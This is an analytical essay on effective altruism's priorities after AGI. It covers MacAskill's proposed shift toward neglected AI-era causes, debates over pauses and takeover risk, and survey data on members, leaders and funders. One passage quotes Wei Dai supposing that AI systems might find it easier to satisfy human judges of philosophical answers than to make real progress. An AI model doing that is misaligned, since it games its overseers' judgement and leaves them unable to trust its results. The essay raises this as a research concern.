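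MacAskill set a higher target for online debate than for courses because he considered the new ideas fresher and because AI already attracts more interest than the movement's other subjects. He did not estimate any of these shares for 2025, so it is hard to say how large a change he was asking for. The AI researcher zdgroff, who had objected to 80,000 Hours' focus on AGI, agreed that the new problems were highly neglected. But he thought a range of causes shows newcomers that people can share principles and still disagree, and he would be concerned if more than 50–60% of the discussion were about AI. Meeting MacAskill's target could push AI's share past that limit if people also kept debating conventional AI safety.

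### Neglected problems and a movement adrift

MacAskill's main reason was that the new causes, taken together, are at least as important as alignment and pandemic prevention but have far fewer people working on them. Fellowships such as MATS train technical AI safety researchers, and MacAskill estimated that some employers paid these researchers around $1 million a year, including equity. Many of the new causes had almost no comparable career path. He also thought these causes especially needed people who are ethically serious, can think calmly about strange ideas, and change their minds quickly.

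MacAskill conceded that this reason might seem weak to someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely. Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped to found the movement, thought MacAskill had conceded too much. In Ord's example, there is a 90% chance that AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a 90% chance that people waste most of the future's value anyway. The chance of a future close to the best is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Solving either problem raises it to 10%. Halving both raises it to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, and would probably be easier. MacAskill replied that he had in mind someone who expects the other mistakes to waste only half of the future's value. In that case, eliminating the risk of takeover raises the expected value from 5% to 50%, and halving both problems raises it to about 41%. He still thought it was better to work on both, because halving two problems is easier than eliminating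 one. But a person who thinks takeover is 90% likely may well believe that nobody knows how to halve that risk either, and the calculation doesn't show where the next researcher would make more difference.

RobertM, who works at Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, rejected the list for a different reason. He expected superintelligence to take control of the future from humans, for better or worse. In that case, most of MacAskill's causes would matter only if they helped to produce a friendly superintelligence. The commenter calebp thought that democracy, persuasion and coups were extremely important for getting through the intelligence explosion, and that work on them was probably more useful than additional alignment work. Much of this disagreement depends on how long people will keep making important decisions while AI improves. If they do so for several years, a coup or a collapse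 of public reasoning could do a lot of damage in that time.

MacAskill's other main reason was that the movement had become "intellectually adrift". He found the EA Forum underwhelming, and thought much of the remaining public debate revolved around a couple of bloggers. Many experienced effective altruists told him they still loved EA but were busy and did not know what they could do for it. He thought online discussion could stabilize as either lively or dull, because good writers join lively forums and leave dull ones. The new causes have many unanswered questions, so they might revive the discussion.

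Several commenters thought this diagnosis was too gloomy or beside the point. The academic lilly wrote that serious EA writing had moved to magazines and journals, where editors and a wider audience scrutinize it more. zdgroff suspected that EA bored people who had been in it for years but was still incisive for newcomers. The commenter cb was wary of arguments that start from the movement's troubles, because people who like EA are prone to motivated reasoning about its future. The importance of the new causes doesn't depend on whether they make the Forum more interesting. Livelier debate is at best a side benefit, and MacAskill himself called it "a very fortunate bonus".

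He added that effective altruists are also more valuable than others within AI safety, the claim that Koehler and her critics had debated. Claire Zabel, whose 2022 memo had asked recruiters to put less emphasis on effective altruism, replied to MacAskill that the shift away from it had since gone too far. But she wrote that most of the movement's leading thinkers still held its values and pursued its goals, and had concluded that this did not require much attention to EA itself.

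### The "PR mentality"

MacAskill thought the core of the movement had adopted a "PR mentality" after FTX, asking what was good for EA's brand instead of which ideas were true, important and underappreciated. He thought this had mainly led to less discussion online and more people believing EA was finished. It also damaged the movement's judgment, since people who avoid unpopular conclusions will miss some true ones.

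MacAskill thought effective altruists had little left to lose by saying something controversial, because their movement was already controversial. They had faced a backlash over FTX, their association with billionaires, a California bill to regulate AI and the firing of Sam Altman. Rutger Bregman, founder of the School for Moral Ambition, agreed in a message that MacAskill posted, writing that EA should have learned moral and practical lessons from FTX rather than lessons in PR.

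The claim about downsides is the weakest part of this argument. As Zach Robinson had acknowledged, the movement's causes share a name, so a controversy over AI rights could also hurt people who campaign for farm animals. David Moss of Rethink Priorities also distinguished two practices that the phrase "PR mentality" can cover. Suppressing an idea, such as concern for animals that may not be sentient, prevents other people from learning about it. Testing how an audience will understand an idea does not, and Moss thought effective altruists did too little of it. Some people, for example, hear "extinction from AI" as a metaphor for losing jobs. MacAskill agreed with the distinction.

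### Better culture or more people

CEA had made growth one of its main goals for 2025. MacAskill was glad of the results but thought that improving the movement's culture was now worth more than adding to its numbers. He explained why with a production function, a formula economists use to relate what an economy produces to what goes into it:

V = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

V is the good that the movement does, K is its money, L is the number of people working in it, and A stands for its culture, institutions and knowledge. MacAskill put α below 0.5 because he thought work on existential risk and better futures depended more on people than on money. He also assumed diminishing returns, since effective altruists take the easiest opportunities first. Raising K^α × L^(1−α) to a power below 1 accounts for this.

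He did not put numbers into the formula. As an example, suppose that α is 0.4, the extra power is 0.8, and A starts at 1.

| Money and people | Good done | Gain from raising A by 10% | Gain from 10 more units of money and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units of each | 39.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 200 units of each | 69.3 | 6.9 | 2.8 |

As the movement doubles in size, a better culture becomes more valuable because it improves the use of everything the movement has, while a fixed addition of money and people becomes less valuable. MacAskill expected both money and people to increase a lot, partly through donations from people with shares in AI companies. He added that recruitment and fundraising take years to produce results, while a change of culture can work faster, which matters if AGI is close. He also thought growth would always attract more attention than culture because it is easier to measure.

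The formula doesn't show that culture is easy to improve. Raising A by 10% might take far more work than recruiting ten more people, and this would be hard to check because nobody can measure A. The formula also treats culture as independent of size. Chris Leong had warned that a movement that grows quickly has less time to teach its newcomers, so growth could lower A. That would strengthen MacAskill's case for attending to culture, but it would also mean that growth and a better culture conflict, which he hoped they would not. MacAskill said that he wasn't an economist and hoped somebody would correct him with a better model, perhaps one in which people spend some of their time improving the culture.

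### Limits on the proposal

MacAskill did not want the movement to commit entirely to AGI. He saw a reasonable chance that AI would not surpass people within ten years. By then, investment in AI would have grown as much as it could, so progress would probably slow and AGI could be much further away. He wanted a movement that could cope with that outcome, and he regarded even his own focus as a plan for the next five years.

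Yarrow, a Forum member, thought MacAskill was still far too confident, and put the chance of AGI by 2032 at less than 0.1%. That estimate looks much harder to defend in late 2026. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, describes an industry alarmed by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and by a report that AI was speeding up AI research. But Yarrow and MacAskill both defined AGI as a system that learns from as few examples as a person does, and a mathematical proof is little evidence of that ability.

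The new causes also had too few organizations and fellowships to take on many people yet, which MacAskill called his biggest note of caution. He expected a period of much discussion of the problems, in which a few people did research or founded organizations while most of those interested followed other careers and planned to switch later.

cb agreed that people might switch in three or four years, but did not want most talented people working on these causes now. The fields were so young, with so little feedback or mentorship, that someone could easily do harm by sending them in a poor direction. The wise and thoughtful people who might avoid this were also well suited to AI safety. Effective altruists, cb added, tend to overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it.

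Waiting to switch fits badly with short timelines, because someone who plans to move in 2029 will be too late to do much if AGI arrives in 2028. MacAskill accepted that work on his causes would achieve less if AGI were only three years away, but he doubted that effort would matter most in that scenario. Events would be chaotic and people would know less about what to do, whereas a longer wait would give the movement time to grow and learn. That is a reason to care about later dates for AGI, but it doesn't help people who think the early dates are likely and want to know how to prepare.

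### Whether the problems need a pause of decades

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who does not call himself an effective altruist, doubted that anyone could deal adequately with all the problems MacAskill raised unless AI development stopped for a long time, perhaps several decades. He thought that protecting digital minds might depend on understanding consciousness, and that AGI might favor the concentration of power whatever people do. Defending the public against AI persuasion might require "metaphilosophy", an understanding of how philosophical reasoning works and when to trust it, which he thought could take decades to develop.

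He worried that if a movement formed around these problems without admitting this early on, its members' jobs, status and identities would come to depend on having promising solutions. People already tend to be overconfident about their own ideas, so these members might struggle to accept that their solutions were inadequate and could become an obstacle to a pause.

MacAskill asked why Wei Dai spoke of reducing the risks to an acceptable level rather than asking how much good each extra bit of delay would do. He supposed that the value of slowing an intelligence explosion rises no faster than the logarithm of its length, so each doubling is worth no more than the one before. Stretching it from six months to a year would then be worth at least as much as stretching it from 10 years to 20, and would be far easier to achieve. He thought most research problems work this way, since there is nothing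 more to gain from a problem once it is completely solved. Even a short delay would also keep people from being taken by surprise.

Wei Dai answered that a near-optimal future may require people to solve several problems, and failing at any one of them could lose most of its value. He illustrated this with a formula:

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

If f is the chance of solving one problem given x years of delay, the chance of solving four such problems is f^4, assuming they are independent.

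| Delay | Chance of solving one problem (f) | Chance of solving all four (f^4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 20 years | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The second decade of delay adds half as much as the first when there is one problem, but slightly more than the first when there are four (0.27 compared with 0.25). MacAskill had used the same kind of multiplication in *Better Futures*.

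Wei Dai's formula conflicts with MacAskill's assumption even when there is only one problem. Going from six months to a year raises f by less than 0.02, while going from 10 years to 20 raises it by about 0.12. With four problems, the longer extension is worth about 28 times as much as the shorter one, but it is also 20 times as long, so a month of delay is worth roughly the same in either case. MacAskill could still reply that the first six months are much easier to get. Which view is right depends on how much people would accomplish in a short delay, and neither had evidence about that.

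Wei Dai gave two more reasons why long pauses might be disproportionately valuable. Scientists might find ways to make people more intelligent, and each new generation would then work on the problems faster. Humanity might also reach a point where it understands the situation well enough to make good decisions about AI, and the last bit of progress before that point would be very valuable.

MacAskill also listed measures that would help without a slowdown. Developers could prepare AI systems to work on these problems months earlier than they otherwise would, and check models for secret loyalties. Wei Dai replied that only humans can judge whether a philosophical answer is good, and that AI may find it easier to satisfy them than to make real progress. He asked what would happen if leaders could not, or should not, trust the results.

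Wei Dai had said that his worry about the movement did not depend on the shape of any curve, and MacAskill did not address it in his calculation. The worry is reasonable, though a movement can reduce the danger by funding some people to argue that its problems are too hard to solve in time.

MacAskill explained his position more fully in February 2026, when the most popular question from listeners to the 80,000 Hours podcast was why he did not campaign for a pause. He said he definitely wanted to slow down, and perhaps stop, once AI could do AI research about as well as people. He thought that would be the most dangerous period, and by then safety researchers would have AI assistants and could study models only one generation behind the dangerous ones. But he thought banning new training runs now would do harm. Less scrupulous companies would catch up with the leaders, and everyone could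 keep building chips. If somebody then broke the pause, AI would improve faster than before because more computing power would be available to run it.

MacAskill preferred less demanding measures that governments were more likely to adopt. For instance, the United States could require developers to publish how each model is meant to behave and provide strong evidence that it behaves that way. He told 80,000 Hours that he also supported preparing for a later pause, such as by tracking the world's computing power. In April 2026, Michael Dickens commented on MacAskill's original post, asking why these preparations weren't a top priority, given that MacAskill favored pausing once AI reached human level. Dickens thought they deserved at least as high a priority as the causes on MacAskill's list, which did not include them.

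OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Their proposal is much closer to MacAskill's position than to a pause of decades.

### Doers, consequentialists and organizers

Nick Laing, who had criticized the tone of 80,000 Hours' announcement, liked the AGI agenda but thought MacAskill was judging the movement by its ideas and neglecting what it achieved. He noted that GiveWell had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, that charities started within EA were winning large budgets outside it, and that campaigners had made impressive progress against factory farming. Because good work can take decades to mature, he was cautious about encouraging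 experienced people to move to the next cause. MacAskill replied that the aim was to do the most good possible, rather than just a lot of good. He expected more change in the next two decades than in the last two centuries, so he would be surprised if the best priorities stayed the same. He also thought that social movements tend to stick to old positions, as when environmentalists oppose nuclear power.

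The two are easier to reconcile than they seem in the exchange. A person with 15 years of experience in malaria control would give up far more by switching to space governance than a 20-year-old who has not chosen a field. MacAskill's targets could therefore apply mainly to newcomers and people already working on AI, for whom Laing also thought the change might be relatively easy.

Raymond D, who works on gradual disempowerment and several of the other problems, worried about who would join these fields. Effective altruists tend to judge actions by their consequences and to think in terms of individuals. He thought this had already shaped MacAskill's list, which includes persuasion and the welfare of AI systems but gives less room to questions about how culture develops or how power shifts from individuals to larger structures. He would not want to press a button that doubled the number of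 people in these fields if all the newcomers leaned consequentialist.

When Wei Dai expressed a similar worry, MacAskill said that EA should not be "THE hub" for this work and that ideally many different groups would be doing it. But he said almost nobody was, and he thought it had been good that effective altruists and rationalists worked on alignment when few others did. Another commenter, Benjamin M., objected that AI ethicists outside the movement had been studying some of these problems, such as AI and democracy, for years. MacAskill's reply to Wei Dai gives effective altruists a good reason to start work, but it doesn't address Raymond D's point that the first people in a small field decide which questions everyone after them will ask. Hiring some of the outside researchers Benjamin M. mentioned would help with that problem.

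Charlie Guthmann, who had spent much of his time at Northwestern University organizing its EA group, thought the whole movement might be beyond repair. In his view, it gave status to thinkers and wealthy people but almost none to organizers, and it had no political structure through which members could hold anyone to account. He complained that it had never formally judged its leaders' conduct over FTX, including MacAskill's, though he thought MacAskill was a good person. He also objected that he could not cast even a token vote against people who had risen through the movement and now wanted to speed up AI. Guthmann suggested copying churches, with buildings and rituals that keep people involved after they have heard all the ideas, and he had begun helping an ethical humanist society instead.

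Nobody replied to him in the thread, although the complaint bears directly on MacAskill's plan. MacAskill wanted to improve the culture largely by persuading well-known, experienced effective altruists to write more, appear on podcasts and attend conferences, which would give more influence to people who already have it. A few months later, he told 80,000 Hours that he was "very pro distribution of power" in a world with superintelligence, but his plan included no change in who makes the movement's decisions.

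### What people had taken up by late 2026

In response to MacAskill's post, Eli Rose said that his grantmaking team at Open Philanthropy was open to funding projects in more of these areas than it received applications for. Toby Tremlett of the EA Forum asked for ideas for events on governance after AGI, and zdgroff put effective altruism back in his Twitter profile. Michelle Hutchinson, who had helped run CEA's search for a chief executive, loved the vision but was less sure about the method. She said that writing on the Forum and going to conferences takes a lot of time and energy, so she would rather create jobs for this than "harangue" people (MacAskill's word) into leaving their own work.

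The Forum held its discussion of *Better Futures* in April 2026 despite its reduced staff, and Forethought had started work on two of its eight proposed projects. These are useful first steps, but at that scale they could employ only a tiny fraction of the 15% of effective altruists MacAskill wanted working on the new causes.

MacAskill followed through on much of what he had personally promised. He had planned to appear on about one podcast a month, with more around the tenth-anniversary edition of his book *Doing Good Better*. He discussed the movement's recovery from FTX and the dangers of concentrated AI power with Harris in *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (Harris, 2026). He also spoke with the political scientist Yascha Mounk about the case for effective altruism and Sam Bankman-Fried's motives.

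On the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill was optimistic about the movement as a whole. Besides the growth that CEA had reported, donations to effective charities had risen by about 40–50% in a year, to around $1.8 billion, and more than 10,000 people had taken Giving What We Can's pledge (Wiblin 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*). He said that if somebody had described the movement of 2025 to him ten years earlier, it would have looked like steady growth, with a "crazy period in the middle".

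These figures describe money and people, which MacAskill had said in October now mattered less than culture. He reported less progress on culture. He said that EA was much quieter online, though he thought it was healthy that fewer people made it their identity. He also seemed to care less about the name than he had in October, when he wanted experienced people to "own their EA affiliation". When Wiblin asked in the interview why someone with an AGI project should tie it to FTX and shrimp welfare, MacAskill answered that he was making no argument about the brand. He said that people who believe women should vote don't call themselves suffragettes, and that he would be happy for the term "effective altruism" to become just as quaint, as long as people kept the mindset.

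That makes his proposal harder to assess. If people take up AI rights or AI character with an EA mindset but without the label, no survey of effective altruists will count them toward his targets. Nobody seems to have published a count of how much of the movement's courses or debate had changed by late 2026. Few people were working on these causes yet. According to Wiblin, Google DeepMind reportedly had no team devoted to AI character, and almost nobody was taking AI rights seriously, though MacAskill expected them to be a mainstream concern within five years. If he is right, people who wait three or four years to switch to AI rights will start just as the subject stops being neglected.

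## What members, leaders and funders wanted

Since 2015, the EA Survey has recorded how much of the movement's resources effective altruists think each cause should receive. *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) reports ratings from about 1,850 people, who scored each cause on a five-point scale from deserving no resources to being the top priority.

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
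|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Climate change | – | 35% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

Respondents rated each cause separately, so one person could call several of them the top priority. At least half of the respondents wanted significant resources for even the least popular causes.

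Members clearly favored global health in 2015. Ratings for most causes rose until 2020, but between 2022 and 2024 only AI and animal welfare gained. Members were therefore moving toward AI before 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AGI, but they were also moving toward animal welfare, and 80,000 Hours was not. About 3,000 people rated the causes in 2022, over a thousand more than in 2024, so some of this change may have come from people leaving rather than changing their minds.

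People's engagement with the movement predicted their survey answers better than their age, gender or student status did. When Rethink Priorities asked how to divide the movement's resources, highly engaged members gave 39% to longtermist causes and 30% to helping people in the near term. Less engaged members gave 30% and 46%. People may come around to AI as they get more involved, or those who aren't persuaded may drift away, as hbesceli suspected. Either way, a survey that reached more newcomers would probably find less support for AI. About 55% of respondents in 2022 were highly engaged, but by CEA's count for 2025, people exploring the ideas outnumbered those at the level of EA Global by about twelve to one.

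Agreement that the very long-term future matters most fell slightly between 2022 and 2024, while the rating of AI as a cause rose. Yarrow asked why anyone would class AI as a longtermist cause when so many people expected the danger within ten years. Rethink Priorities replied that people who rated AI highly gave almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes. But that option was labeled "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone who worried only about dying in an AI catastrophe would have chosen it too. People who agreed with the statement about the long-term future also tended to rate AI higher, which is better evidence of a link between longtermism and support for AI work.

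### Two claims about the members

zdgroff objected to 80,000 Hours' new focus, claiming that existential risk was not most members' top cause and that about 30% of members would not have gotten involved if the movement had not focused on their top cause. *EA Survey* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) has the figures for checking both claims. It covers the 2022 survey and a follow-up of about 600 people the next winter.

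In 2022, existential risk was the top cause of a majority of survey respondents if ties count, and of the largest minority if they don't. 64% of respondents gave their highest rating to at least one longtermist cause, such as AI, pandemics or nuclear war, and 47% gave it to at least one near-term human cause, such as global poverty. Both figures include the 26% who gave their highest rating to both kinds. Without them, 38% put a longtermist cause first and 21% a near-term one. Another 16% gave their highest rating to neither kind, mostly choosing something like animal welfare. It is therefore defensible to say that most members did not put existential risk first, but this could easily give the impression that members as a whole preferred something else. Only the less engaged did, by 31% to 26%.

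The 30% figure is accurate but easy to misread. In the follow-up survey, 31.5% thought they probably would not have gotten involved if the movement had not worked on the causes that interested them at the time, while 57% thought they probably would have. Some of the 31.5% must have come because of AI. If a third of them did, 21% of members would probably have stayed away from a movement that worked only on AI. Most respondents also said the movement's ideas had drawn them in more than its causes. The question was about the whole movement, so it can't show how many people would stay away because one organization had narrowed its work. zdgroff used the figure only to argue that 80,000 Hours would miss part of its potential audience, and Arden Koehler agreed that it might.

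### A debate in the same week

EA Forum members were halfway through a weeklong debate on a question close to Forethought's when 80,000 Hours made its announcement. Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) asked whether the next talented person or funder would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction than by improving the futures in which we survive. Users placed their avatars on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and could explain their choice.

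Several people favored preventing extinction because they doubted that anyone could do much to improve the future if humanity survived. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thought increasing the value of good futures was probably more important but "much less tractable". Toby Tremlett was also uncomfortable doing more to shape the future than making sure there was one, because he suspected that a vision of the future he would have welcomed a century ago would seem bad to him today. Kenneth Diao replied that this argument was self-defeating, because if people's visions of the future are that unreliable, the future may not be worth saving.

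zdgroff thought survival was probably good, but he was more confident that improving the future would be good, if it could be done. He suggested work on democratic institutions for the age of AI and on political processes for digital minds. Derek Shiller thought few people were working on how to reach a worthwhile future. OllieBase objected that practically every political movement is trying to do that, and Shiller answered that most of them assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years.

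The votes would be a poor measure of support for Forethought's agenda because participants understood the question differently. Two people who both wanted to prevent an AI takeover could have voted at opposite ends of the scale. Tremlett had defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so it would not include a case where AI killed everyone but survived itself. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted the definition and therefore classed most work against AI takeover as improving the future. William Kiely thought the definition completely changed the meaning of the statement, and ignored it when he voted.

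### Leaders and staff

The people who lead or fund the movement's community-building answered similar questions for two meetings of the Meta Coordination Forum. *Key EA decision-makers on the future of EA* reports a survey that 41 of 45 invited people completed before the 2023 meeting, most of them in early August. Many of the people behind the decisions of the next two years were on the guest list, including Zach Robinson, MacAskill, Max Dalton, Claire Zabel, Niel Bowerman and Koehler. Another 25 people answered Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* at the 2024 meeting. The table compares the average share of resources that leaders and members wanted each kind of cause to receive.

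| Cause | Members, winter 2023–24 | Leaders, 2023 | Members, 2024 | Leaders, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 23% | 47% | – | 27% |
| Existential risks, including AI (2023), or longtermist causes (2024) | 39% | 65% | 35% | 45% |
| People in the near term | 30% | 14% | 37% | 23% |
| Animals | 24% | 12% | 24% | 24% |

In 2023 leaders wanted twice as much for AI as members did. A year later they were much closer to the members. Highly engaged members wanted 39% for longtermist causes and less engaged members wanted 30%, and leaders were closer to the highly engaged members than the two groups of members were to each other. But the leaders may not have changed their minds. The 2024 meeting dealt mainly with branding and funding, so the organizers invited different people, and the two surveys divided the causes differently. Leaders in 2024 were also less inclined to promote AI safety more than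 other EA ideas, by an average of more than a point on a seven-point scale, though the different guest list could explain that too.

80,000 Hours announced its focus on AGI about two months after Rethink Priorities published the 2024 results. Leaders wanted only 27% of the movement's money to go to AI, but this was compatible with 80,000 Hours' decision, because a movement can reach that share through a few organizations that work only on AI. For the same reason, these averages can't show whether CEA was right to refuse to work only on AI.

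The 2023 answers give more detail on what leaders wanted CEA and 80,000 Hours to do. Leaders mostly agreed that AI safety outreach should usually avoid EA ideas, as Zabel had argued (5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7), and that the top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups (also 5.4). They leaned against making every EA Global conference about a particular cause (3.1), but *Update on cause area focus working group* reports that three members of a small group wanted CEA to run only conferences on specific causes or questions, although everyone preferred the existing EA Global to no conference.

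The leaders also estimated how likely it was that some neglected cause deserved over 20% of the movement's resources. The median estimate was 10%, but the average was 26% because a minority thought it quite likely. Several respondents named digital sentience or governance after AGI, both of which MacAskill put on his list two years later.

CEA's staff favored a broad range of causes. *What do staff at CEA believe?* (Lizka, 2023) describes a rough survey at a staff retreat in April 2023, which 31 of about 40 people answered. They could choose as many "key priorities" for EA as they liked, and the median person chose five. Of the 30 who answered that question, 26 chose AI, 22 chose farmed animals and 21 chose global health. Only two chose solely causes usually associated with longtermism. Thirteen respondents considered AI the biggest issue facing humanity. Staff did not have to rank their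 choices, so the survey doesn't show what they would have given up for AI. It does suggest that when CEA refused to specialize, it was following its staff's views as well as its tradition.

### The invitation loop

In his 2024 post on CEA's principles, Robinson described how relying on such surveys can reinforce a focus on existential risk. CEA had partly deferred to experts and to people in important roles at EA organizations. If those people say in a Meta Coordination Forum survey that existential risk deserves more attention, CEA can use their answers to justify focusing on it. The organizers of the next forum then invite more people who work on existential risk, who give the same answer more strongly.

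In 2024, a different guest list came with a much smaller share for AI. This shows that the loop is not inevitable and that the answers may depend heavily on who is invited. An event's reading material could also influence answers. In the discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders*, a critic suggested that memos for the event had done so. An organizer replied that many people had probably completed the survey before reading the memos, and that many would already have thought about the questions.

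Robinson had reservations about each group that CEA might consult. He thought experts on choosing causes might be people who like esoteric conclusions, and that highly engaged members were likely to agree with the movement's existing ideas. It reassured him somewhat that the groups largely agreed, though they influence one another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. At the CEA retreat, only four people said they tried to work out much of their ranking of causes for themselves, and 17 combined their own thinking with deference to others. Leaders reported that their organizations deferred considerably to Open Philanthropy when setting priorities (4.4 out of 7), and much less to CEA (2.1).

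The organizations also influence members' opinions. Koehler told zdgroff that 80,000 Hours had long prioritized existential risk more than the community as a whole did, and that this had influenced the movement, in her view for the better. Almost a quarter of the newest members in 2024 had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours. If members agree with an organization that taught them how to choose a cause, their agreement is weak evidence that it represents them.

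This gives some support to Robinson's refusal to copy the priorities in community surveys. He had argued that some members have thought much harder about causes than others and that newcomers' priorities are likely to change. His critics' best reply was about legitimacy. Oliver Habryka compared CEA to his own organization, which runs LessWrong. He said authors and commenters had invested in the site and would rightly be furious if he banned longstanding contributors, even if he thought it was for the best. On this view, members have a claim on CEA because they helped build what it runs, whether or not they are good at ranking causes. That is a clearer reason to inform members and listen to them than to divide a conference according to a poll. Arepo, for example, asked CEA to publish a breakdown of its funding.

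The organizers of the 2023 forum also surveyed the wider community, but they mentioned the survey in only one EA Forum post, and 36 people replied. Michel, who wrote up the results, regretted not publicizing it more and warned that the replies were probably unrepresentative. Some respondents complained that AI safety had come to dominate the movement and made it harder to work on anything else. Others worried about the movement's reliance on Open Philanthropy, and one wanted an "Open Phil 2.0 and 3.0". A random sample of members, drawn by someone outside the forum, would be a better way to learn what members think than an open invitation or a guest list.

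### The main funder

In 2024 most of CEA's money came from Open Philanthropy's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team, which focuses on dangers from new technology. Robinson said he would probably feel it was wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. CEA also had to show progress on the measures the team cared about to get more funding. Robinson was interested in running more events on animals and global health, but expected some funders to be less willing to pay for community-building. CEA was in much the same position as the local organizers hbesceli described, whose grants depended on the career changes CEA wanted to see.

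Jason had earlier compared CEA to an imaginary Center for Medical Studies that gets about 80% of its money from people interested only in cardiology. The center hires cardiologists, steers students toward cardiology and devotes one of its main conferences to it. Jason found this acceptable but thought the center should not have a name that suggests a balanced view of medicine, and should make very clear that it doesn't speak for the whole profession. The commenter AGB quoted the comparison to explain why CEA might need a new name. AGB thought it possible, though far from obvious, that CEA's funding was so narrow that it had to focus on its funder's priorities to survive.

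Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has also long been a major funder of 80,000 Hours. The best evidence that its money did not decide the matter is that 80,000 Hours chose to concentrate on AGI while CEA refused. Zabel, who led the team that provided most of CEA's funding, had urged recruiters to rely less on EA ideas, but CEA made those ideas its mission. The foundation also paid for work outside AI, supporting Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. If Eli Rose's team was getting too few applications to work on MacAskill's new causes, a shortage of founders was probably holding those causes back more than the funder was.

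Funders and organizations mostly seem to have agreed that AI mattered greatly. Both 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority by 2016, and people later moved between them and CEA. Open Philanthropy led on some practical choices. Its priorities were one reason Robinson gave for devoting CEA's 2024 Bay Area conference to catastrophic risks. Leaders also reported deferring to Open Philanthropy, which suggests that they adjusted their plans to it. However, the guest list included some Open Philanthropy staff, and the average doesn't show how those staff answered.

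A large funder can also have influence without giving instructions. If it supports the groups it finds most promising, those groups grow and their leaders get invited to the next forum, while a group with other priorities may never become large enough for anyone to ask its opinion. The surveys can't measure this effect because they reach only the people who were funded or found the movement anyway. The clearest test would be to see what CEA does when most of its money comes from someone else.

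### Other sources of money

CEA aimed to reduce the movement's dependence on one funder, and merged with EA Funds partly for that reason. The best result so far has come from the Animal Welfare Fund, which raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Robinson and Howie saw this as proof of what the other funds could do with full-time leaders. The funds for global health, EA infrastructure and the long-term future were in "maintenance mode" until they had such leaders. CEA expected to relaunch the Long-Term Future Fund with an updated scope and a new name. In January 2026 it brought in Loic Watine, previously a senior leader at the research organization Innovations for Poverty Action, to run EA Funds and develop its strategy.

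The $9.9 million helps balance the money for AI, and is almost half of what CEA spent on its own operations that year ($21.8 million). But it does little to make CEA more independent. CEA wanted its new fundraisers to raise money for EA Funds to give away, not for CEA's own costs, so the Animal Welfare Fund could grow tenfold while CEA still relied on a single foundation to pay its staff.

Small donors are unlikely to fill that gap soon. At EA Global and smaller conferences in 2025, 151 people pledged to give 10% of their income and another 205 made trial pledges. Giving What We Can estimates that these pledges will lead to about $2.6 million in additional donations over the donors' lifetimes. When Rethink Priorities asked leaders at the 2024 forum to imagine a very large new funder, they said their organizations could together use another $86 million well in one year. The average was about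 $7.8 million, which implies about eleven organizations. The leaders also estimated that outreach to very rich people was 7.5 times as valuable as outreach at top universities, though some of them were at the forum because they worked in fundraising.

MacAskill expects billions of dollars in donations from people who have become rich through AI companies. That would be far more than the leaders had asked for, and it could free organizations such as CEA from depending on one foundation, but it might not widen the movement's priorities. People who have worked at AI companies are likely to think AI matters a great deal, and some may be reluctant to pay for campaigns against their former employers. If Holly Elmore is right that the movement already treats support for Anthropic as non-negotiable, donations from its staff could reinforce that. However, donors who came to AI through effective altruism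 may still care about malaria or factory farming, and highly engaged members wanted more than half of the movement's resources to go to non-longtermist causes.

The new money would also come from hundreds of people with shares in the same few companies, who could all become much poorer in the same month. After FTX's collapse, organizations have good reason to wait until these donors have sold their shares before hiring staff or starting programs that depend on their donations.
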